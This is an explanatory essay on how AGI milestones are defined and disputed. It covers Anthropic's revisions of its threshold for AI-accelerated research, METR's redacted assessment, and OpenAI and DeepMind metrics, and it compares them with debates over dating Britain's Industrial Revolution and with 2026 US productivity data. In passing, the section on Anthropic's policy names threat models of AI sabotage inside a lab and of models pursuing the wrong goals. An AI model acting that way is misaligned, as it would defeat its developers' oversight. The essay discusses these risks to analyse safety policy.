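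His count for the ten tasks has also varied somewhat. Around the launch he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of them, in a comment reproduced in a thread called *On Progress Toward AGI*. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports him saying that Astra met one or two. The most likely candidates are learning new games, for which the ARC-AGI-3 result is strong evidence, and converting proofs, given what Astra did with Navier–Stokes. The judges might still decide that a few hundred levels of abstract puzzles don't count as "almost any" video game.

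The last row of the table reflects the oldest meaning of the word. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that AI became general once it mastered language, because people could then ask it to do almost anything. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already said so in 2023. They treat generality and skill as separate, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Anyone who accepts this view has to agree with Huang that AGI has arrived, but date its arrival several years earlier than he does.

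### Keeping the word or dropping it

Helen Toner, a policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, thinks people should stop using the term "AGI". She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single object from a distance but a spread of separate points close up. AI has improved very unevenly, so systems can meet different definitions of AGI many years apart. If it had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, a system would have met all the definitions at about the same time. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others put it a decade or more away.

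Toner suggests that people say what they expect to change and why. Someone worried about mass unemployment could talk about AI that adapts as readily as a worker does. Someone worried about losing control could use Cotra's milestone of AI that no longer needs humans. People who only mean that AI will get much better can use "superintelligence" for now. She admits that this term is also vague, but thinks what it describes is still distant.

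Todd agrees that precise milestones are better and would replace the term if he could. His examples include AI that can do most remote work as cheaply as a skilled person, and AI that can build its own chips and power supply. But he sees a reason to have some word for the human level. AI that can do only part of what people do is a tool that makes them more productive, while AI that can do almost all of it would be more like an addition to the workforce. Growth might then accelerate in a way it didn't with electricity or computers. He worries that if people call today's systems AGI and life goes on much as before, they'll conclude that AGI was never a big deal.

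The alternatives to "AGI" also have problems. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects, so the term doesn't specify which abilities would cause them. "Human-level AI" suggests something that resembles a person, but the first transformative systems may be excellent at research and very poor at ordinary errands. None of the alternatives has caught on, although "AGI" itself is less well known than its users imagine. Todd cites figures suggesting that about 70% of people at the biggest AI conference know what the letters stand for, compared with about 10% of the public.

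A new word would also leave the incentives unchanged. Companies would presumably compete to announce that they had achieved whatever replaced AGI, and critics would have reasons to resist. If AGI is one of Gallie's essentially contested concepts, as Aguilera Briones suspects, people will fight over its successor in the same way. Using a measured milestone with written criteria avoids much of this, but it answers a smaller question.

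Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, has replied to the case against the term "artificial general intelligence" that a destination grows vaguer as people get near it, and that this doesn't make it meaningless. For a driver 500 kilometres from Paris, the name on the road signs is enough to head in the right direction. At the ring road the driver also needs a street, and passengers may disagree about whether the suburbs count as Paris.

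The same thing happens with dates. Suppose a system met the loosest definition of AGI in 2022 and another will meet the strictest in 2042. In 1972 those events were 50 and 70 years away, so "AGI in about 60 years" was a useful forecast. In 2026 one is in the past and the other is 16 years away. Toner grants that the term was useful when AI was far from meeting any definition of it, so she and Irving disagree less about its history than about whether it is still useful.

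## Company thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

OpenAI and Microsoft dropped their AGI clause before anyone had to apply it, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has applied a milestone of its own. Since October 2024 its safety policy has included a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The worry is that better AI will help build still better AI faster than anyone can prepare for the results, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wrote the threshold, has revised it four times and decides for itself whether it has reached it. In November 2026 it told investors that it had, based on what it expected to happen rather than what it had seen.

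### Four revisions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* ties safeguards to what its models can do. In October 2024 the company changed self-replication from a trigger for stricter safeguards to a checkpoint for further tests, and made the ability to do AI research a trigger instead. A model would reach the new threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or if it caused "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling includes better methods as well as more computing power, so a training method that gets the same result from half the chips counts the same as doubling the chips.

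In March 2025 Anthropic separated the researcher test from the acceleration test and put numbers on the acceleration. It estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computing power used to train leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms had been worth another 2.8-fold, and that improvements made after training had added roughly 3-fold:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Models would reach the threshold if the world's most capable model made two years of such progress in one year, an increase of 35 × 35 = 1,225 times, which Anthropic rounded to "~1000x". The increase could be "observed or projected", so a forecast was already enough.

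On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published a rewritten policy without that threshold. The change can be reasonably defended, because in 2025 the company had described the danger at that level as sabotage by AI inside Anthropic itself, and the new policy has a separate threshold for AI systems in a position to carry out sabotage. Still, dropping the threshold just as its models were getting close to it is likely to raise suspicion.

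The remaining threshold was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of progress or only doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic chose the pace of progress, which is harder to double because putting twice as much work into research doesn't necessarily make it move twice as fast. It also added an alternative test, whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

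The April text also changed the comparison from a historical average to the pace Anthropic would expect if AI made no significant contribution to the research. If progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI, but AI kept the pace unchanged, the company would have met the April threshold. In July Anthropic ruled this case out by also requiring progress to be twice as fast as its fastest earlier pace, measured over at least three generations of models.

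| Version | What has to double | Compared with | Does a forecast count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Growth in the effective computing power behind the world's best model | The average for 2018–2024 | Yes ("observed or projected") |
| February 2026 | AI progress | 2018–2024 | Not stated; a model "could" do it |
| April 2026 | Progress in overall AI capabilities | The pace expected without AI's help | Yes ("observe or expect") |
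| July 2026 | The same | That pace, and the fastest earlier pace | Yes |

The July revision made the milestone harder to reach while models were approaching it, which is the usual sign of moving the goalposts. But the reason for the change was sound, and would have been sound earlier. Anthropic wanted to detect the start of a runaway process, and a flat trend gives little reason to expect one. The 2025 version would also have excluded a flat trend, because it used a historical average as its yardstick. The July version uses the fastest pace on record, which is a higher bar. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

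### What reaching it requires

The consequences of crossing the threshold have changed more than its definition. If a model dramatically accelerated AI research, Anthropic's 2025 policy required, at a minimum, security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing it, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing the wrong goals. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

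Since February 2026, Anthropic has recommended protections of that strength for the whole industry but promised less itself. At the threshold, it will run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, examine its models' behaviour, and publish a risk report and have at least one outside expert review it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises this commitment as pursuing the relevant goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

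Reaching the threshold can still delay a model if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will have a comparable model soon, or if every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither situation looks likely while several companies are racing. The threshold became harder to reach in July, when reaching it already had much milder consequences than before.

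### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In May, the evaluation group METR (2026), which measures how long a software task AI can finish, found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and it overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research a lot before it could do all of it.

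Anthropic then let METR investigate independently from 12 August to 29 October. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR at length, METR saw internal test results, data on computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys and internal analyses, and interviewed about 15 key employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

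METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

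The result depends on which models go into the calculation. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more when it released Opus 5.5 and at 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. METR could also use unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that someone with only the released models could have argued that there was one sudden jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

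METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's highly uncertain estimate that about 80% of the current speed-up came from the use of AI. Most of that came from AI helping people, and AI made few contributions entirely by itself. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they gave for an earlier model a few months before. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and faster employees don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

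A model by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, helps explain the difference, though some of his colleagues disagree with it. If research also strictly requires work other than writing code, faster coding can help only up to a point. A researcher who spends half the week coding could do at most twice as much research even if coding took no time, so they could truthfully report coding 12 times as fast while getting less than twice as much done.

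### What Anthropic took out

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public and, by METR's account, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its conclusions and to disclose that they depended on redacted material. According to Infobae, METR admitted that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that some METR staff disagreed about how to read the data.

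Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risk that METR was worried about. This is a real dilemma, because with the redactions outsiders can follow the argument from the index but mostly can't test the 80% figure or METR's tentative finding that nothing obvious would stop the acceleration over the next 12 months.

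METR also reviewed both the public and private versions of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic uses these reports to tell the public whether it has crossed its thresholds, so an understatement in one matters more than it would in a product announcement.

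### Twice as fast as what

METR's headline speed-up of 1.9 compares the present pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. If the normal pace were 20% higher than METR assumed, the speed-up would fall to about 1.6.

Anthropic's policy asks for a different comparison, with the pace it would manage now without AI's help. METR's figures allow a rough estimate. Call the old pace 1. The current pace is 1.9, an increase of 0.9, and if AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its share is 0.72. Without AI the pace would therefore be 1.18, and

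1.9/1.18 ≈ 1.6

| Current pace (old pace = 1) | Pace without AI's help | Speed-up from AI | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 | No |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 | No |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | No |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 | Yes |

This calculation assumes that AI gave no help in the earlier period. It gave some, so the true ratios are probably a little higher. Even so, METR's central estimates fall just short of a doubling on Anthropic's terms, and only the top of its range reaches one. The July rule adds a comparison with the fastest earlier pace, which can only make the test harder to pass.

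After reading her METR colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra, who proposed the milestone of self-sufficient AI, thought that the threshold had already been crossed. Her reading is plausible if expected acceleration counts, because METR saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration. The case is weaker if only the acceleration that had already happened counts.

### Met by expectation

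Anthropic drew the same distinction on 10 November, when it amended its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. It wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

The policy treats an expected doubling in research speed the same as an actual one, so Anthropic was applying an existing rule. An expectation is also a sensible trigger, because safeguards that begin only after the doubling may come too late. But the policy doesn't specify how soon the doubling must be expected or how likely it must be. OpenAI's Charter also tied a promise to a forecast, though it suggested a better-than-even chance within two years as the trigger. Anthropic could have declared its threshold met much earlier, or waited longer, and outsiders would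 have struggled to show that either decision was wrong.

### OpenAI's intern and Google's steady line

OpenAI named its milestones after research jobs. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Because the intern was a target, OpenAI had an incentive to announce success, whereas crossing Anthropic's threshold brings the company extra duties.

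OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. That figure was for October, and it was up from 23% in March, so the odds of success had grown about 2.9-fold in seven months. If they kept growing at that rate, the agents would reach 90% in early 2028, roughly when OpenAI wants its automated researcher. But two data points are too few for a reliable forecast, and a researcher's projects last far longer than four hours.

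The average also covered very uneven results. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The success rate depends on which tasks researchers assign, too. It will rise if they learn to assign the tasks the agents do well, even if the agents don't improve, and fall if they assign more ambitious ones.

Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu,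 called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

| | Anthropic, as METR measured it | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Growth of a benchmark index | Share of short research tasks that agents complete | Growth of its own index |
| Result | 1.9 times the earlier rate | 23% in March, 46% in October | Steady |
| Main gap | Tasks that are easy to check | No measure of overall pace | No estimate of the pace without AI |

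Most of this apparent conflict arises because the measures differ. OpenAI's success rate could double while the company's overall progress stayed on trend, because each model has to improve just to keep the trend going. One company could also accelerate while another didn't. Google's two statements are harder to reconcile, since they give different explanations for its gains. Both could be true if AI's help was making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic's April wording would have counted that case as dramatic acceleration, but its July wording excludes it.

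Pooling the companies' figures would create another problem, because the total's growth rate also depends on each company's share of it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The total sped up largely because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, became a bigger part of it, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold.

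Applying these thresholds requires knowing how fast each company would be moving without AI, which nobody can observe directly. A company could get a better estimate by having some of its teams work without AI for a few months, but it has little reason to do so while its rivals are still using AI.

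## Dating the Industrial Revolution

Anthropic had to judge whether progress had doubled while it was still under way. Economic historians face a similar question about British growth two centuries ago, and even with hindsight they haven't agreed on a date. The Industrial Revolution was the change from hand production to machines, factories and coal power that began in Britain. Most writers follow T. S. Ashton, who in 1948 dated it to 1760–1830. In the 1960s, it seemed that national income had jumped in the later part of that period, but by the 1990s most specialists thought that growth had risen gradually and that the biggest rise came after 1830.

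### Four estimates of the same decades

Nobody at the time kept regular accounts of Britain's national income, so historians have to reconstruct them from sources such as tax returns, trade records and farm accounts. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the standard reconstruction in 1962. Nicholas Crafts revised it in 1985, and again with Knick Harley in 1992. Stephen Broadberry and four colleagues published a new series in 2015, built from quantities of goods and services.

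| Estimate | Growth of output per head, 1760–1800 | Growth of output per head, 1800–1830 | Total rise per head, 1800–1830 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deane and Cole (1962) | 0.52% a year | 1.61% a year | 61% |
| Crafts (1985) | 0.17% | 0.52% | 17% |
| Crafts and Harley (1992) | 0.22% | 0.47% | 15% |
| Broadberry and colleagues (2015) | 0.37% | 0.19% | 6% |

The first two rows give the growth rates that Mokyr compares in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*. The other two give the growth of total output, from Broadberry and van Leeuwen's *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* (2010) and Crafts's *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (2019), minus population growth of about 0.8% a year before 1800 and 1.4% after.

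In Deane and Cole's figures, growth per head tripled around 1800, which seemed to fit the "take-off" that the economist W. W. Rostow had popularised two years before their book. In the 2015 figures, growth slowed. Some of that slowdown depends on the years chosen, because a single year can fall in a boom or a slump. In a 2010 paper that preceded the 2015 book, Broadberry and van Leeuwen found growth per head of 0.25% a year between 1801 and 1830, or 0.42% when they compared ten-year averages, both far below Deane and Cole's 1.61%.

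### How the take-off disappeared

One source of the trouble was an index of British industrial output built by the German economist Walther Hoffmann. He had usable records only for industries that made up 56% of the total, so he scaled up their weights to cover the rest. This nearly doubled the influence of cotton and iron, which were growing much faster than almost every other industry, and so the index overstated industrial growth.

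Suppose cotton and iron make up 12% of industry and grow 6% a year, while everything else grows 1%. Industry as a whole then grows

0.12 × 6% + 0.88 × 1% ≈ 1.6%

Hoffmann's method gives cotton and iron 12 of the 56 points he could measure, a weight of 21%, which raises the growth estimate to 2.1%. Harley and Crafts independently noticed this problem and corrected it by scaling up only the other industries.

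Harley's *British Industrialization Before 1841* used new indices and found that industry had grown about a third more slowly than previously thought. This meant that industrial output in the middle of the eighteenth century was nearly twice as high as earlier estimates, because historians know the level of output at the end of the period much better than at the beginning. For example, if output grew 2% a year for 60 years instead of 3%, it must have started about 1.8 times higher to reach the same level. Britain had therefore done a good deal of its industrialising before the accepted start of the Revolution.

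Estimates for the early nineteenth century had a different problem, the price index. Deane and Cole started with incomes in money and divided by prices to get real output. By their estimate, national income rose from £232 million in 1801 to £340 million in 1831. If prices fell by 35% over those years, real output grew about 2.7% a year. If they fell by 10%, it grew about 1.6%, so the result depends heavily on the index. These rates are close to the old and new estimates of total growth, but later researchers also revised the money totals, so the match doesn't show how far prices fell. Crafts calls Deane and Cole's index inappropriate. In 1985 he had already found the growth it produced in trade and transport implausible.

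Broadberry and van Leeuwen avoided much of this by using quantities such as crop yields from farm accounts, tons of bar iron and, for the printing trade, the number of new books in English. Where there was nothing to count, they still had to make assumptions. For example, they assumed that the output of domestic servants grew in line with the population.

In 1994 the historian Javier Cuenca challenged the revised figures, arguing that cotton prices fell faster than Crafts and Harley allowed, so cotton output must have grown faster. Mokyr calculated that this would make total output 75% higher in 1801 than in 1760, instead of 49%. Population grew by about 40%, so output per head would have risen by 25% instead of 6%. Crafts and Harley replied that Cuenca's numbers implied an improbably large cotton industry in 1770. The totals for this period remain fairly uncertain, but even Cuenca's estimates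 don't support the earlier view of a sudden leap.

### What the national average leaves out

Some historians concluded that there had been no Industrial Revolution. In *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1990; journal version 1992), Berg and Hudson replied that national totals are the wrong measure, because a few industries and regions could grow very fast while the average barely changed. They added that these totals also poorly capture changes in how people organised work and the work of women and children, on whom many of the new industries depended.

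Industries and regions certainly changed. According to Mokyr, cotton output grew 1.37% a year from 1700 to 1760 and 7.57% a year from 1760 to 1800, while annual growth in leather output rose from 0.25% to 0.57%. Coal-fired blast furnaces arrived in south Staffordshire in 1766, and within a generation there was so much smoke and flame that people began to call the district the Black Country.

National growth could stay slow while a modern sector grew quickly, because that sector started small. In Mokyr's example, a modern sector with 10% of output grows 4% a year and a traditional sector with the other 90% grows 1%. The whole economy grows 1.3% at first. After 30 years the modern sector has 21% of output, and the economy grows about 1.6%. The two sectors are equal only after 74 years, or in 1834 if the example starts in 1760, when growth reaches 2.5%. Neither sector's growth rate changes in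 this example, so national growth rises gradually, with no single moment when it accelerated.

Deane and Cole themselves suspected in *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959* that explaining growth through national income totals "runs the risk of obscuring the significant factors".

Berg and Hudson also thought the split between modern and traditional sectors was too neat, because traditional workshops improved their methods as well. The economist Peter Temin supported this view with indirect evidence from trade figures. Britain kept exporting linen, glass, beer, buttons and soap as well as cotton, which would be hard to explain if productivity in the traditional trades had stood still.

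Crafts and Harley wrote that new industrial methods had created a genuine revolution, visible in Britain's economic and social structure, even if it had less effect on growth than people once believed. So the two camps agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Berg and Hudson seem right that a national average is weak evidence about whether Lancashire had changed. But their reply doesn't show that the average Briton of 1830 was richer than the slow growth figures imply, and those figures are the relevant ones for dating when living standards took off.

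### A date for every measure

Mokyr sorts writers on the period by whether they think competitive markets, factories, national growth or technology mattered most. Their choice largely determines how sudden the Revolution looks and when they say it started.

| Measure | What happened | Date it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of workers in farming | Much of the move into industry came between 1522 and 1759 | Before 1760 |
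| Energy use | Coal supplied about half of the energy in England and Wales | Around 1700 |
| Patents | A sharp upward kink | Late 1750s |
| Cotton output | Growth rose more than fivefold | After 1760 |
| Output per head | Growth reached about 1.2% a year | After 1830 |
| Output per hour worked | Growth went from 0.29% a year to 1.11%, then 2.06% | After 1830, and again after 1856 |

The energy figure comes from the historian E. A. Wrigley. Most of that early coal heated homes and workshops rather than driving machinery. Steam engines came later and took a surprisingly long time to affect productivity much. Crafts estimates that they added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830, or roughly 1% over the whole 70 years. Patents are a flawed proxy for invention, since people may patent more because patents have become more useful to them, without inventing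 more.

The farming figures were revised most recently. In *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, Crafts took account of new evidence that Britain was considerably more industrialised in the mid-eighteenth century than he and others had assumed. Fewer people had therefore moved into industry during the Revolution, so more of industry's growth must have come from higher output per worker. This raised his estimate of industrial productivity growth, though not to the level writers had claimed before an earlier revision lowered it.

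People at the time could see that something was happening, but they couldn't tell whether it would last. In 1814 the Scottish merchant Patrick Colquhoun wrote that nobody could contemplate the progress of British manufactures without "wonder and astonishment". Earlier spurts of growth had faded, however, and several leading economists expected this one to fade too. The growth continued, which is the best reason for calling it a revolution, but that doesn't show which year it began. Mokyr goes as far as to say that, strictly, the Industrial Revolution did not "happen", and that later historians found it convenient to give one name to many separate events.

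Economists who identified the Industrial Revolution with faster national growth kept that milestone but had to abandon its date when the measurements of growth changed. For AGI, by contrast, the definition itself changed.

### Transformative AI, tested on Britain in 1800

AI forecasters used the Industrial Revolution as a benchmark. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that the charitable funder Open Philanthropy roughly defined "transformative AI" as future AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. In a later note, Open Philanthropy stressed that it meant something far larger than what people usually call a "transformative technology" or a "fourth industrial revolution". It estimated at least a 10% chance of such AI by 2036.

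Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) point out in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that the term "transformative AI", unlike "human-level AI", doesn't imply that people should worry mainly about humanlike or general systems. But no one can measure whether a change is "comparable to the industrial revolution", so forecasters replaced that phrase with growth rates. In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or 20–30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. Other forecasters have simply used 30%.

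Britain in 1800 fails these tests. Its total output grew 0.67% a year from 1700 to 1760, so a tenfold acceleration would have meant 6.7%. From 1780 to 1800 it grew 1.48% a year, a little over double the earlier rate, and output per head grew 1.8 times as fast as before. Britain would also fail on the older estimates, since Deane and Cole's 1.61% for the years after 1800 was less than four times their own figure for 1700–1760. Cotra's test also applies to the world economy, of which Britain was then only a few per cent, so British growth was obscured in the world figures much as Lancashire's was in the British ones.

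The revision does matter for a less demanding test, such as a doubling of growth per head. By 1830, Britain would have met this test on Deane and Cole's figures but not on Broadberry's, which show slower growth after 1800 than before 1760. On Broadberry's figures, Britain would not have met it until the 1830s.

Output per hour gives the oddest date for the Industrial Revolution. It grew 0.25% a year from 1700 to 1760, so a tenfold increase in the growth rate would be 2.5% a year. In Crafts' figures, Britain's growth rate reached 2.06% in 1856–1873, fell, and first passed 2.5% between 1950 and 1973. The tenfold rule therefore puts the Industrial Revolution about 190 years after the patents.

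The growth-rate definitions are much stricter than the one they replaced. An AI that raised growth as much as the Industrial Revolution did in its first 70 years would count as transformative for Karnofsky, provided the later effects also followed, but would fall far short of the tenfold rule. The rule can be defended on the grounds that growth did rise about tenfold over several centuries, so it sets the right order of magnitude for people who expect AI to compress such a change into a decade or two. Under this rule, however, a forecast of "no transformative AI by 2040" is consistent with changes as large as those Britain went through between 1760 and 1830, and readers may not realise this.

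Karnofsky's wording has the opposite weakness. It depends on a technology's eventual effects, so cotton machinery already counted as transformative in 1800, though nobody could have known that then.

### American growth in 2026

The same question now comes up every quarter, when new US productivity figures appear. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) reports the rise in output per hour over the year to the third quarter, which is healthy but ordinary by historical standards. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Growth has therefore picked up, but the pickup began about three years before ChatGPT came out, and growth in the latest year was no higher than the average since 2019.

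Federal Reserve staff economists reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They judge that AI's effect on national productivity looks small so far and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has earlier causes. They found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

Spending on AI is far more visible than its results. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) puts spending on building and equipping data centres at around $840 billion a year, about 2.5% of GDP. He ran the extra spending since mid-2024 through the Federal Reserve's model of the economy and found that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3% in total by the third quarter of 2026. Spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds to other countries'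 output. The effect on GDP is about 0.6% when it includes the boom in share prices, which makes people feel richer and spend more.

The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) reports earlier estimates that AI investment was responsible for 92%, 39%, or practically none of US growth in 2025. The estimates differed largely because of how economists treated imports, an accounting choice that, like the weight of cotton in Hoffmann's index, most readers of the headline never saw.

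Furman's 0.3% also measures only how building data centres affects demand, and leaves out what the computers inside help people to produce. He thinks there are some signs of that second effect, but calls them "debatable and not large".

Productivity growth of 2.1% a year doesn't settle whether AI is transformative, for the same reason as in Britain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has transformed 2% of the economy, where output per hour now grows 30% a year, while the other 98% still grows at the old 1.5%. If the share of hours worked in each part stays fixed, output per hour across the whole economy grows about 2.1% that year.

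| Years from now | Share of output from the transformed part | National productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 7% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 20% | 7.1% |
| 20 | 74% | 22.7% |

Productivity growth is 2.1% at the start of this path, but it could also be 2.1% if AI had contributed nothing and something else had caused the pickup. Economists can't distinguish the two cases from the national figure in the first year, and by the fifth the figure would still be within the range the United States has seen before.

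The path isn't a forecast, and there is a good objection to it. When an industry becomes very productive, its prices fall, and if people don't buy correspondingly more, its share of the economy shrinks. The slow part of the economy then still limits overall growth. The cotton industry grew so large partly because cheap cloth sold in enormous quantities. Nobody knows yet whether the same will be true of cheap legal advice or cheap software, and the answer probably differs from one product to the next.

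The 2.1% figure does rule out the claim that AI has already transformed American productivity as a whole. Berg and Hudson's approach, which examines whether gains in particular industries are spreading to the rest, is likely to be more useful for judging where things are heading. The national figures are too rough to pick up a small effect. When the Bureau published its third-quarter estimate, it also raised its second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1%. That 0.7-point correction is ten times what Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add to productivity growth in a year.
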